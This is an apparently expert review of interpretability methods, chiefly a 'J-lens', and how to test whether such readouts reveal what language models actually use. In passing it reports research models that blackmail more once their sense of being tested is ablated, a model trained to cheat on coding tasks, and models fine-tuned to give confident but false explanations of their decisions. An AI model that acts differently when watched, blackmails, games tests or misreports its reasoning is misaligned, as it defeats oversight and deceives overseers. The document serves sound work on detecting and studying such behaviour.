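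The BBH score is hard to interpret because every prompt in this set starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and Donnelly and colleagues found that this word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token of the user's message, before the model had read any of the problem, the extended list scored 0.975. The original list scored 0.022 there, which is almost perfect prediction in the wrong direction. Neither score can reflect the model recognizing a test from the problem's content, and some of the 0.777 further on may come from the same difference in format.

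A high AUC on every set wouldn't show that one threshold works across all of them, because each AUC compares only prompts from the same set. If coding prompts generally score higher than conversations, a threshold chosen on conversations could flag nearly every coding prompt.

Probes did no better. One probe, built from sixteen pairs of statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", scored 0.931 on BBH but 0.477 on WildChat. At the start of the model's reasoning, its BBH score was only 0.427. A direction that distinguishes explicit statements about testing can apparently fail to detect a test that the model has to infer.

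The best of the ten probes came from places where the original model had written that it might be in a test, and its median score was 0.661. For comparison, the researchers ran twelve neutral directions through the same procedure. The 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores had a median of 0.692 across the four sets, so the best probe was not clearly better than a high-scoring neutral direction.

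### Choosing the words after seeing the scores

The rise from 0.531 to 0.717 may be evidence that Gurnee and colleagues chose too few words, but the extended version also subtracts a different set of words, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the longer list.

The higher figure also comes from the best of 242 combinations (22 readouts at 11 positions), which Donnelly and colleagues chose using the same four prompt sets on which they report its score. Random variation can't account for all of the result. Judging by the confidence intervals, the best of 242 uninformative readouts would probably have a median below 0.55. The greater danger is that a list will pick up some incidental difference between prompts with and without the sign, like the first word in BBH. This becomes more likely as researchers try more lists and positions.

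The extended list's median depended heavily on the choice of position. It was about 0.69 at the start of the model's reasoning, but between 0.48 and 0.56 at the other nine positions.

Results under other system prompts give a rough idea of how the extended list does on prompts that played no part in the choice. At the same position, the list scored 0.530 and 0.492 on MMLU under two system-prompt conditions, 0.566 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 0.588 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The comparison is inexact because the system prompts differ, but all four scores are much closer to chance than 0.717.

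None of this weakens Donnelly and colleagues' conclusion that the lens is not yet a reliable detector. Picking the best combination favours the lens, and the lens still failed on Triggers. The selection would matter if someone quoted 0.717 as the accuracy to expect on new prompts.

Word lists can also depend on the test data in less obvious ways. The extended list includes "placeholder", which is an unusual word for evaluation in general. The Triggers prompts include placeholders as hints that the tasks are artificial, so whoever wrote the list may have had those prompts in mind. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes taking its Chinese words from the model's own reasoning. This is a sensible way to learn a model's vocabulary, as long as the reasoning comes from prompts outside the test.

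In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues openly chose which words to ablate using the same six versions of the prompt that they tested on. They picked words for artificiality that appeared in the readouts, such as "fake" and "scenario", and ablated those words' vectors. The share of responses in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 to 13. Because the ablation is an intervention, choosing the words this way doesn't make the effect spurious. But we don't know whether the same list would work on a new prompt, where the model might represent its suspicion with other words.

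Researchers can fix this by holding out whole prompt sets, as with task families. With four sets, they can choose the list and the position on three, report the score on the fourth, and repeat with a different set held out each time.

### Interventions can create unfamiliar states

Even on an ordinary prompt, an intervention can put the model into an internal state that it never reaches in normal use. The later layers will compute something from any state they receive. If the answer changes, the change may be an artefact of the unusual state and therefore weak evidence of how the model normally works.

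The coordinate swap has this problem to some extent by design. Because most of the variance in a concept's representation lies outside the J-space, swapping "spider" for "ant" probably leaves a state that represents an ant in the J-space and a spider nearly everywhere else. It's hard to think of an ordinary prompt that would produce this combination. The swap also gives "ant" the strength "spider" had, which may be more than a real question about ants would produce, and the double-strength version makes it stronger still.

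How much this matters depends on the result. Damage to the model would not particularly favor the answer "6", so it is a poor explanation when a swap produces exactly the answer that is right for an ant. It is a much better explanation for a fall in accuracy or a switch between two options.

Gurnee and colleagues checked for damage in an experiment where models described their stream of consciousness. Ablating the J-space greatly reduced experiential language in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while other perturbations of the same size left it close to normal. In the smaller Haiku 4.5, the ablation made the text less coherent before it changed the style, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

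Two changes of the same size can still be very different in how unusual they are. Suppose that over ordinary prompts, a model's states have a standard deviation of 10 along direction a and 1 along direction b, which is at right angles to it and uncorrelated with it. A shift of 5 along a is unremarkable, but along b it goes far outside the normal range. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

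d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the ordinary states and Σ is their covariance matrix. A shift from the mean along a gives d² = 0.25, and one along b gives d² = 25. Researchers could choose control directions that match the intervention in both d and size. Even then, a state at an ordinary distance can combine features that never occur together, as the state with both an ant and a spider might.

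Donnelly and colleagues took a more practical precaution when they steered their model away from representing an evaluation. They added a vector at six layers and checked the model's accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no reasoning questions. When the vector was 12% as long as a typical residual-stream vector, the sign appeared in 46.6% of answers instead of 98.1%, and accuracy hardly changed. At 14%, the sign appeared in only 29.6% of answers, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points, so damage to the model may have caused some of the further decrease in the sign. The stable accuracy at 12% makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the effect there, though it doesn't prove that the internal states were normal.

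### Reading a failure

Suppose a swap works on short English questions but fails on Welsh ones. The model may still infer "spider" but represent it in a way that the J-lens vectors miss, in which case the method has failed. Or the model may compute the answer differently in Welsh, for example by recalling the whole fact in one step.

Activation patching can distinguish between these explanations without using a lens. Researchers run the model on another Welsh prompt, record the whole residual-stream vector at some layer and position, and copy it into the run they want to test. The other prompt might describe an ant without naming it and ask where it lives. Researchers would then copy the vector from the end of the ant's description to the end of the spider's description in the question about legs.

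If the answer changes from 8 to 6, the copied state must have carried information about the animal, since the other prompt never mentioned legs. So the swap missed something the model can use. If the answer stays at 8 even though the same procedure works at that layer in English, the model probably doesn't rely on a representation of the animal at that point in Welsh. Researchers should try several layers and positions before concluding this, because the information may just be in a different place.

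When patching suggests that the method is at fault, refitting the lens on other Welsh text can narrow down the cause. If the swap works with the new lens, the average matrix was the problem. If the swap still fails, the problem may be the vocabulary, and a vector for a Welsh word or for a phrase might work.

Gurnee and colleagues used patching to check the J-lens on arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and patching showed that the same depths mattered for the calculation. If the two methods agreed on sums like this but disagreed on word problems, that would be a good reason to doubt the J-lens.

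Knowing how a model behaves can help researchers interpret an empty readout, but it doesn't always settle what the readout means. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the readout at the start of its response, but on other prompts they did not appear at any stage of training. The researchers consider this consistent with misbehaviour that is specific to coding. That explanation fits the final version of the model, which behaved well in chat, but it fits less well with an earlier version that they describe as broadly misaligned. The lens may have missed something in that earlier version.

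A method can also appear to fail because the label is unreliable. When acting as an agent, Donnelly and colleagues' model produced the sign in only 6.3% of cases on one benchmark and 0.4% on another, even when the system prompt said it was being evaluated. The model seems not to have learned to use the sign in that format, so any method scored against the sign there would appear to fail, even if its findings were correct.

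Triggers passes this check, because the sign appeared in 87.9% of answers when the system prompt mentioned an evaluation. But some of its labels may still be wrong, because the trained model may recognise a prompt as a test without producing the sign. On Triggers, the original model often wrote that the user might be testing it. Across all the benchmarks, the trained model used the sign less often on prompts where the original had written this (10.6%) than on the rest (23.7%). It mainly uses the sign on questions that look like exam questions. If a lens correctly detected that the model had recognised a test when the sign was absent, it would be scored as wrong.

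## How can a test tell content the model uses from content that is merely present?

A readout can be correct on every kind of prompt and still describe content the model doesn't use to produce its answer. To test whether the model uses the content, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes too. Two-hop questions suit this test well because the model has to infer one thing to work out another, and only the second appears in the answer. In the question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the first hop goes from webs to the spider and the second from the spider to 8.

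*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes 50 such questions with known intermediate concepts. For each question, the researchers picked a random concept from the same category as the intermediate one and swapped the two at every token position. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's most likely next token. This happened on 54% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

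As with the single spider swap, damage to the model is a poor explanation for answers this specific. The comparison between models is less certain because, with 50 questions, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 40% to 67% for Haiku and from 56% to 81% for the other two.

Swaps can also change a plan or a decision. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 finished the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The readout at the start of the second line already included "fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", although they had swapped only the rhyme word.

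In another prompt, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt said that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and to answer with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the readout contained words like "repeat" in the happy version and words like "switch" in the sad version, although both versions mention both strategies. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" contents reversed the model's choice in each version.

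### Does the swapped concept already contain the answer?

A less interesting explanation for the two-hop results is that the vector for "ant" might contain a little of "6", so swapping in "ant" would also swap in the answer.

In that case, swapping the intermediates should start to work at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. But in Sonnet 4.5 it started to work earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by applying each swap over different ranges of layers and recording how much it favoured the new answer.

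This comparison uses only trials on which the swap succeeded, and a median doesn't show whether the gap is small or absent on some questions. Neel Nanda found that, on some prompts, swapping the answer in an open model worked about as well as swapping the intermediate. Some successes could therefore come from an answer hidden in the vector, even if most do not.

Nanda also considered a subtler alternative, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Suppose the model represents Paris roughly as the sum of a general French direction and a direction for capital cities. It could then work out in parallel that champagne is French and that the answer is a capital, and add the two directions. Swapping France for China would change the sum to Beijing, even though the model had not used "France" to look anything up.

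The formula for the coordinate swap shows what this alternative predicts. If c_s and c_t are the strengths of the source and target concepts in the state, the swap changes the state by

h_patched − h = (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

On Nanda's alternative, each capital's vector is the country's vector plus the same extra direction k:

v_Paris = v_France + k and v_Beijing = v_China + k

The k cancels when we subtract, so v_Beijing − v_Paris is the same as v_China − v_France. If the two vectors in each pair also have equal lengths, the size of the change depends only on this difference and the state. Swapping the countries would then be the same operation as swapping the capitals, so both should work equally well at every layer.

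In the layers where the model has probably computed the intermediate but not yet the answer, swapping the intermediate works considerably better, so Nanda thinks his alternative is unlikely. The result also counts against the simpler idea that the vectors for France and Paris merely overlap.

The alternative also fits some questions much better than others. Spiders and scorpions both have eight legs, so if adding the same leg-counting direction to either animal's vector gave the vector for "8", the two animals' vectors would have to be identical. A successful swap is therefore better evidence of a lookup when many concepts share an answer than when each has its own, as countries do with capitals.

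By the same reasoning, the choice between A and B is strong evidence, and Nanda found it particularly convincing. "Repeat" means A only because the previous choice was A, so it's hard to see how a fixed vector for "repeat" could contain the answer. A translation example is weaker evidence. Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". When they swapped the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". But the English and Chinese words for "long" probably have similar vectors, so the swap may have brought in the answer directly.

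### Splitting a concept vector

A successful swap shows that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but a direction outside the J-space might do so equally well, in which case the J-space would have no special role. To test this, the researchers needed a representation of each concept made without the J-lens.

For verbal report, they asked the model "Tell me about" a concept, recorded its state just before the response, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then found the combination of 16 J-lens vectors, with no negative coefficients, that came closest to the result. This divides the concept's vector u into a J-space component and a remainder:

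u = u_J + u_R

In the naming experiment, the researchers swapped each of these two parts. Swapping the J-space component brought the new item into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 5%. Swapping the J-lens vectors themselves did so on 88%. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, although the researchers had rescaled all the changes to the same length.

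The researchers got a similar result when they injected a concept while the model read a prompt about detecting implanted thoughts. Injecting "lightning" led the model to report lightning when it named the thought, but didn't make it say the word earlier in its response. The J-space component produced such reports nearly as often as the J-lens vectors did, while the remainder produced few, even at several times the strength.

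Because the first experiment rescales the J-space component and the remainder to equal lengths, it measures what each does per unit of length, which may differ from what each contributes in ordinary use. If the J-space component has 6.5% of the variance, the remainder is about √(0.935/0.065) ≈ 3.8 times as long, so the rescaling makes the J-space component nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it was in the original vector. The injection experiment partly addresses this concern, because the remainder did little even when it was much stronger.

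We should also expect the J-space to do best on verbal report, since the lens comes from effects on the model's output. Two-hop reasoning is a harder test. For 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the intermediate concept by averaging the model's states over other prompts that implied the same concept, then subtracting the average over all the intermediates. Because these other prompts hinted at the concept in different ways and asked different questions about it, the averaging should have removed most of what was specific to one clue or answer.

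They split each probe as before, this time with 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials on which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The altered remainder may have produced the 28% success rate by affecting the answer directly, or later layers may have used it to write the new concept into the J-space. To separate these routes, the researchers clamped the concept's J-space coordinates, holding them at their values from an undisturbed run. Success fell to 6%. The 95% confidence intervals, about 20–38% without the clamp and 2–12% with it, don't overlap.

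Changing the remainder can change the answer, apparently mostly by changing what the J-space contains later on, so it would be wrong to call the remainder unused.

The clamp may hide some direct influence that the remainder would have on its own. Suppose the intermediate is China and the researchers swap only the remainder, from China to France. The clamp stops "France" from entering the J-space, but it also keeps "China" there at its usual strength. The later layers then receive conflicting information and may follow the J-space. Swapping the J-space component also creates a conflict, at least initially, and in that test the answer followed the J-space on 61% of trials. This is good evidence that the J-space matters more when the two conflict. To test the remainder alone, researchers could set the J-space coordinates for both countries to a neutral value, such as their average over many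 prompts, and then swap the remainder.

### Two reasons for a failed swap

The same swaps failed on 30% of the two-hop questions in the larger models. The models may not have been using the intermediate concept on those questions, or the swap may have changed the wrong direction.

To test flexible use, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap, such as France for China, to questions about a country's capital, language or continent, and repeated this with other kinds of concept. Only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at ordinary strength. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words.

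Failures occurred mainly where the source concept was only weakly present in the readout to begin with. The researchers measured this presence as the cosine similarity between the model's ordinary state and the concept's J-lens vector. Similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

We should expect this from the swap formula, which changes the state in proportion to c_s − c_t. If the lens measures almost no "seven" and almost no "four", exchanging them does almost nothing. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, a weak reading could mean that the model handles small numbers outside its workspace. It could also mean that the vector for the word "seven" points the wrong way.

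A swap test can miss content the model uses if the lens vector is poorly aligned with the model's own representation. Suppose the model represents seven with strength 5 along some direction, and the J-lens vector for "seven" has a cosine of only 0.1 with that direction. If the vector for "four" is at right angles to both, the lens will measure a strength of 0.5 for "seven" and 0 for "four". Swapping these two strengths reduces the model's own representation of seven only from 5 to 4.95, so the answer will almost certainly stay the same, even if the model depends entirely on that representation.

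At least some failures are caused by using the wrong direction. The researchers tried 112 swaps, 53 with concepts whose names are one token and 59 with longer names. The J-lens did much worse on the longer names, while the template lens, which has a vector for the whole word, did no worse on them. Both methods were tested on the same model and the same swaps, so the J-lens's extra failures must have come from its vectors.

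Two vectors can also decode to the same word even though the model's output depends more on one than the other. On two-hop questions, ablating the J-lens vector for the intermediate answer changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as ablating the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens vector.

If a swap fails, a researcher can therefore learn a lot by building a second vector from the model's states, as in the two-hop component test, and swapping that vector.

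| J-lens swap | Swap with the second vector | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The model uses the content, and the lens has found it |
| Fails | Works | The model uses the content, but the lens has the wrong direction |
| Fails | Fails | The model doesn't use the content there, or both vectors are wrong |
| Works | Fails | The second vector is poor, or the J-lens vector changes something else, such as the answer |

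If both swaps fail, it can help to patch in the whole state from another prompt, which doesn't require knowing any direction. For number words, a second vector that worked would support the misalignment explanation. If even the whole-state patch failed at every relevant layer and position, it would be more plausible that the model doesn't rely on a changeable representation of the number there.

### A test with three possible answers

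The only outcomes of interest in the spider swap are that the model keeps the answer 8 or changes it to 6. The answer should change to 6 whether the vector already contains "6" or the model looks up an ant's legs, so the researchers had to use indirect evidence such as depth. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) designed a test in which the competing explanations predict different answers.

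The experiment used small networks made of separate modules that send messages to each other. The source module has information about who holds each object. The receiver module has information about where each person is and has to answer the question "Where is the football?"

In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, called the donor, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers run the network on the original input but replace the source's message with the one it produced on the donor input.

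| What the receiver does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room, where Jeff is in the original input |
| Relays an answer that the message already contains | Kitchen, where Bill is in the donor input |
| Recombines it with its own memory | Hospital, where Bill is in the original input |

An ordinary patch would use a donor that differs only in who holds the football. Bill would be in the hospital in both inputs, so relaying and recombining would give the same answer. He and Wu therefore kept only cases in which all three answers differ. They selected these from the facts in the inputs, without looking at any network's answers.

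### Trying the test on networks with known computations

To show that the test gives correct results, He and Wu used networks whose method of answering they already knew. In one design, the receiver's decoder got only the source's message, so the source had to compute the whole answer. In the other, the source sent information about a person and the receiver looked that person up in its own memory. They trained two networks of each design and ran 1,024 cases on each. All 4,096 answers matched the known computation.

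They then trained two models with the same architecture, in which the source could read both memories. For the first, they randomised the receiver's records during training, so only the source could work out the answer. Both models got at least 511 of 512 held-out questions right, and both failed without the channel. An ordinary patch moved both to the donor's answer every time. But in the three-answer test, the first model relayed the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the second recombined in all 512. Accuracy, ablation and ordinary patching had not revealed this difference.

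When the researchers randomised the receiver's records on only a quarter of the training examples, four more models learned to relay, doing so in 428 to 512 of 512 cases, even though the receiver could have looked up the right answer on the other three-quarters of the training examples.

The test can also show that a network hardly uses the messages it receives. He and Wu trained two models in which a single module could read every record and also received broadcasts from a shared workspace. When they replaced the broadcast with one from another input, none of 2,048 answers changed. When they set everything the modules received from the workspace to zero, the models still got 2,017 answers right.

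### The main result and what ablation would have missed

The researchers' main system is Access-First Global Workspace (AFGW), a language model with 6.9 million parameters. Its modules can exchange information only through a learned workspace, and training rewards only the final answer. AFGW runs four rounds for each word or part of a word it generates. In each round, the modules read from their memories and write messages, and then every module receives a weighted mixture of those messages.

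He and Wu trained four versions, which answered 98% of held-out questions that needed both memories. After a single transplanted message, the models gave the answer that recombination predicts in 97.2% of 2,048 cases and the donor's answer in 1.0%. Without the transplant, they gave the answer that recombination predicts in 0.4%. This is very strong evidence that the receiver combines the message with its own memory.

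Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that needed both memories, and by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one. The size of the larger drop is misleading because part of it came from how poorly the models used the information they still had. An ideal guesser using only the receiver's memory would have answered 46–53% of the questions that needed both memories correctly, while the models answered only 21–27% correctly.

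Ablation can also miss content that a model uses. In two further models, the researchers added a second route between the modules and switched off the workspace on half the training examples, so that either route would be enough. Switching off the workspace then reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 out of 512 in one model and 6 in the other. But transplanting a message produced 76 and 134 answers that recombination predicts, compared with 3 and 2 when the researchers substituted random noise of the same size. The workspace still influenced many answers, even though the models could nearly always do without it. The tasks that Claude could still do after J-space ablation might include cases like this.

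### Finding where the message acts

A transplanted message can affect the receiver's answer by changing the query that the receiver uses to search its memory, or by entering the receiver's internal state directly. He and Wu separated these two effects by mixing the broadcast from one run with the queries from another. The table gives the percentage of answers that match recombination.

| | Original queries | Queries caused by the transplant |
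|---|---|---|
| Original broadcast | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| Transplanted broadcast | 0.4% | 97.2% |

In the restoration test, the researchers kept the transplanted message but put back the original queries. The complete original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the message needs to change the queries to have its effect. In the installation test, they kept the original message and inserted only the altered queries. This reproduced the transplant's answer in 2,047 cases, so changing the queries is also enough to produce the effect.

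Both tests are needed. Suppose an effect is the product of the broadcast b and the query q, where each is 0 in the original run and 1 after the transplant. Restoring the original query after the transplant makes the effect 1 × 0 = 0, which might suggest that only the query matters. Installing the new query alone in the original run makes the effect 0 × 1 = 0, which shows that it also needs the new broadcast.

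The researchers also checked that restoration did more than disturb the query. Random changes of the same size left 93–97% of the transplant's effect in place. They also ran a transplant from a second donor, in which a third person, Cara, held the football. Installing the queries from that transplant produced the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 when they were not installed, so the query specifies which person to look up.

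The clamp in the two-hop experiment works much like restoration, and swapping only the J-space component is similar to installation. He and Wu designed their network, though, so they could list every route from the message to the answer. In Claude, researchers can hold some J-space coordinates fixed, but they don't know how many other routes remain.

### What changes in a larger model

AFGW is useful for checking a method, but it is much simpler than a production language model. Its main test worlds contain four people, four objects and four places, with questions in a few fixed forms. Most importantly, the researchers divided its memory so that the modules had to communicate. In an ordinary transformer, the source and receiver may not be separate components, and everything shares the residual stream. The 97% success rate therefore doesn't indicate how clear the result would be for Claude.

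He and Wu tried the test on a pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model generated a name and later had to look it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the name's representation raised the number of answers that matched the recombination prediction from 12 to 71 out of 128. Restoration and installation both worked for 70 of the 72 answers that changed, compared with 2 when the researchers used random parts of the attention pattern. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance where the name was represented and what would read it. Finding this out is much of the difficulty for a word in a J-lens readout. He and Wu suggest workspace-like representations in large models as the next target, and say that their tests apply once researchers know which parts of the model read those representations.

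Researchers could use invented facts to design a test with three possible answers. Suppose a prompt says that on a distant planet spiders have five legs and ants have nine, then asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has there. If researchers replace the model's internal vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", a model that ignores the change should answer 5. A vector that contains an ordinary ant's leg count should push the answer towards 6, and a model that looks up ants in the prompt should answer 9. An answer of 9 would be hard to explain by anything already in the vector, because ordinary text doesn't associate ants with nine legs. An answer of 6 would be ambiguous, since the model might have looked up real ants in its stored knowledge.

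The researchers would first have to check that the unmodified model follows the invented facts for both animals. They would also have to restrict the swap to the question, because applying it everywhere could exchange the animals in the list of facts too. Ants would then have five legs, and a model that used the swapped content would still answer 5.

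## Does the method beat asking the model or reading its output?

Suppose a lens finds "spider" in a model's internal state, and a swap confirms that the model uses it to count legs. The readout has passed a hard test, but nobody needed it to learn what the model had inferred, because anyone who reads the prompt can work out the animal and the model will name it if asked.

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method also uses its internal states. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an elicitation confounder in comparisons between the two. If prompting the model or reading a transcript could reveal the answer, a white-box tool may appear to help even though its access to internal states added nothing.

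Report tasks are the weakest test of whether a readout beats asking the model or reading its output, because the model's answer states the latent fact. They can still show whether a readout is correct, but not whether anyone needed it. Ambiguous prompts are a little better, since the text alone doesn't settle whether the model will call a sentence Danish or Norwegian, but a researcher can still find out by asking the model. A readout is useful in practice mainly when the model can't or won't say what the researcher wants to know.

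Zhong and colleagues express this as a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be a transcript of the model's past answers, V any explanation the model gives, W the tool's output, X a new prompt and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible prediction of Y. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term contains the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the transcript, the explanation and the new prompt. If this information is zero, the tool can't improve the best prediction. If it is above zero, the limit is loose. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of new information, while the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats.

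### What a reader can learn from the text alone

The simplest baseline is to give another language model the same prompt and ask it the same question. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, did this for two methods that pass the target model's internal vectors to a second model, the verbalizer, which answers questions about them in words. For example, the target model might read about the United States, and the researchers would ask the verbalizer for the country's currency.

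The baseline received the original text and the question, but no internal vectors. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 0.64 across six kinds of fact. Of the two methods, LIT also averaged 0.64 and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. LIT scored higher than the baseline on some kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays (0.84 against 0.76 with Llama), but access to the internals gave no general benefit.

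Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's internal vectors. An ordinary copy of Llama, given the reconstructed text, also averaged about 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. In another test, the verbalizer and the target model had different knowledge, and the verbalizer's answers often reflected its own instead of the target's.

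The J-lens doesn't use a second model, so it can't go wrong in quite this way. But a person still has to interpret its list of words, and has usually read the prompt. An auditor who sees "fake" and "scenario" after reading an implausible story about blackmail may base their interpretation mostly on the story. Researchers could measure the prompt's influence by giving some interpreters only the prompt, some only the list, and some both.

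*A topic detector not a lie detector* (2026), a forum post that has not been peer reviewed, gives a clear example of a readout that repeats what the prompt already shows. It pairs 95 prompts on which a model was likely to conceal something with controls of the same structure, such as "Is Taiwan a sovereign, independent country?" and the same question about Iceland. The J-lens separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.97 at proper nouns, but only 0.55 when the researchers pooled all the tokens. The lens had detected sensitive topics, which a list of place names could also do. A better control would keep the topic the same and compare a version of the model that answers the Taiwan question with one that deflects it.

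### Models that explain themselves well, badly or not at all

Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark, Pando, to control how much a model reveals when asked. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to make 720 models that each answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. The models decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each prompt gives ten fields of information, and the rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. In the policy scenario, for example, a rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. The rule is stored in the model's weights, so reading the prompt doesn't reveal it.

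A third of the models were trained only on the decisions. Another third also learned to explain each decision correctly, as in "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to give a confident explanation based on a different rule that used none of the real rule's fields.

To score an interpretability tool, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 ten random inputs, the fine-tuned model's decisions on them, and the tool's output on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the fine-tuned model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The score is the percentage of predictions that were correct. In one black-box baseline, GPT-5.1 received only the ten inputs and decisions. In another, it also received the fine-tuned model's own explanation, which the researchers obtained by starting that model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

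The table gives the average scores, with 240 models in each column.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

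The gradient method measures how much a small change to each field's input vectors would shift the model's preference between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching (RelP) uses a modified calculation to get similar scores. Circuit tracing is meant to map the chain of internal features that leads to the answer.

RelP helped most, adding 4.7 points when the models gave no explanation and 3.7 when they gave a false one. Ordinary gradients added 2.9 and 2.6. When the explanations were faithful, RelP's gain over the ten examples alone was larger, at 6.4 points, but asking the model added 8.8. A researcher who had tested RelP only on these models, without asking them for an explanation, would have reported an impressive result and missed that asking worked better.

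Zhong and colleagues summarise the gains from gradient-based methods as 3 to 5 points, and say the other white-box methods stayed within about a point of the ten-example baseline. In their full results, the gains range from 2.6 to 6.4 points, and circuit tracing scored as much as 2.3 points below the baseline. GPT-5.1 apparently could not always ignore an unhelpful tool, as the best possible predictor could.

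Each average has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way. Because every method was tested on the same models, the differences between methods are probably more certain than these intervals imply. Gains also depended on the number of examples. With only three, RelP's lead over the examples alone grew to about ten points in the conditions with no explanation or a false one.

### How much of the gain comes from the internals?

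The ten-example baseline measures what GPT-5.1 could infer from the examples, which may be less than they contain. Zhong and colleagues also ran a program that samples decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions, about as well as gradients and close to RelP when the explanations were false. The program had no access to the internals, but it had the advantage of being built for rules that are trees. A few points of improvement can therefore come from using the transcript better.

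The evidence for RelP is clearer when we measure whether the inferred rule includes the right fields. F1 combines the share of included fields that are right with the share of right fields that are included. When the models gave no explanation, F1 was 61.6% with the examples alone, 68.0% with the tree program and 78.4% with RelP. So RelP provided information about the rule that the tree program missed. Accuracy improves less because a correct prediction also requires the right numerical thresholds.

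To see why the tools differed, the researchers analysed each tool's scores for five fields in 80 of the car models. With RelP, whether a field was part of the rule explained a further 56% of the variance in its score, after accounting for which field it was and what value it had. With the logit lens, this figure was only 2%, while which field it was explained 47%. The logit lens detected content that was present, but it mostly scored a field like "brand" the same whether or not the model used it.

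Pando did not test the J-lens, and its gradient results don't apply to it, because gradients describe one decision on one prompt, whereas the J-lens averages over many contexts. The J-lens might share the logit lens's weakness on Pando's prompts, since they name every relevant field. But the J-lens is mainly meant to find concepts that the prompt doesn't name, and Pando doesn't test that. A fairer test would use a rule that depends on a fact the model has to infer. For example, a model might approve only trips to Europe, from descriptions that never name the country.

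The benchmark also doesn't directly measure the gain in the formula, which is how much a tool helps someone who already has the model's explanation. In the main comparison, each version of GPT-5.1 received either the explanation or a tool's output, but not both. We therefore know that asking the model beats RelP when the explanations are faithful, but not whether RelP would still help someone who had already asked.

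### A lens against a word count

Reading the transcript can be a strong baseline even without a language model to interpret it. A comment under Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a test of a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B. The commenter used a model organism that sometimes follows a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and tried to detect when it had done so. They say they registered the evaluation in advance, including the margin by which the lens had to win.

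On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746. A baseline that used only the words in the text, giving more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the required margin, so the commenter concludes that the lens's advantage over just reading a transcript is unproven. This unreviewed comment covers one lens and one model organism, so it is weak evidence about the J-lens in general, but few tests of the lens have used such a simple baseline.

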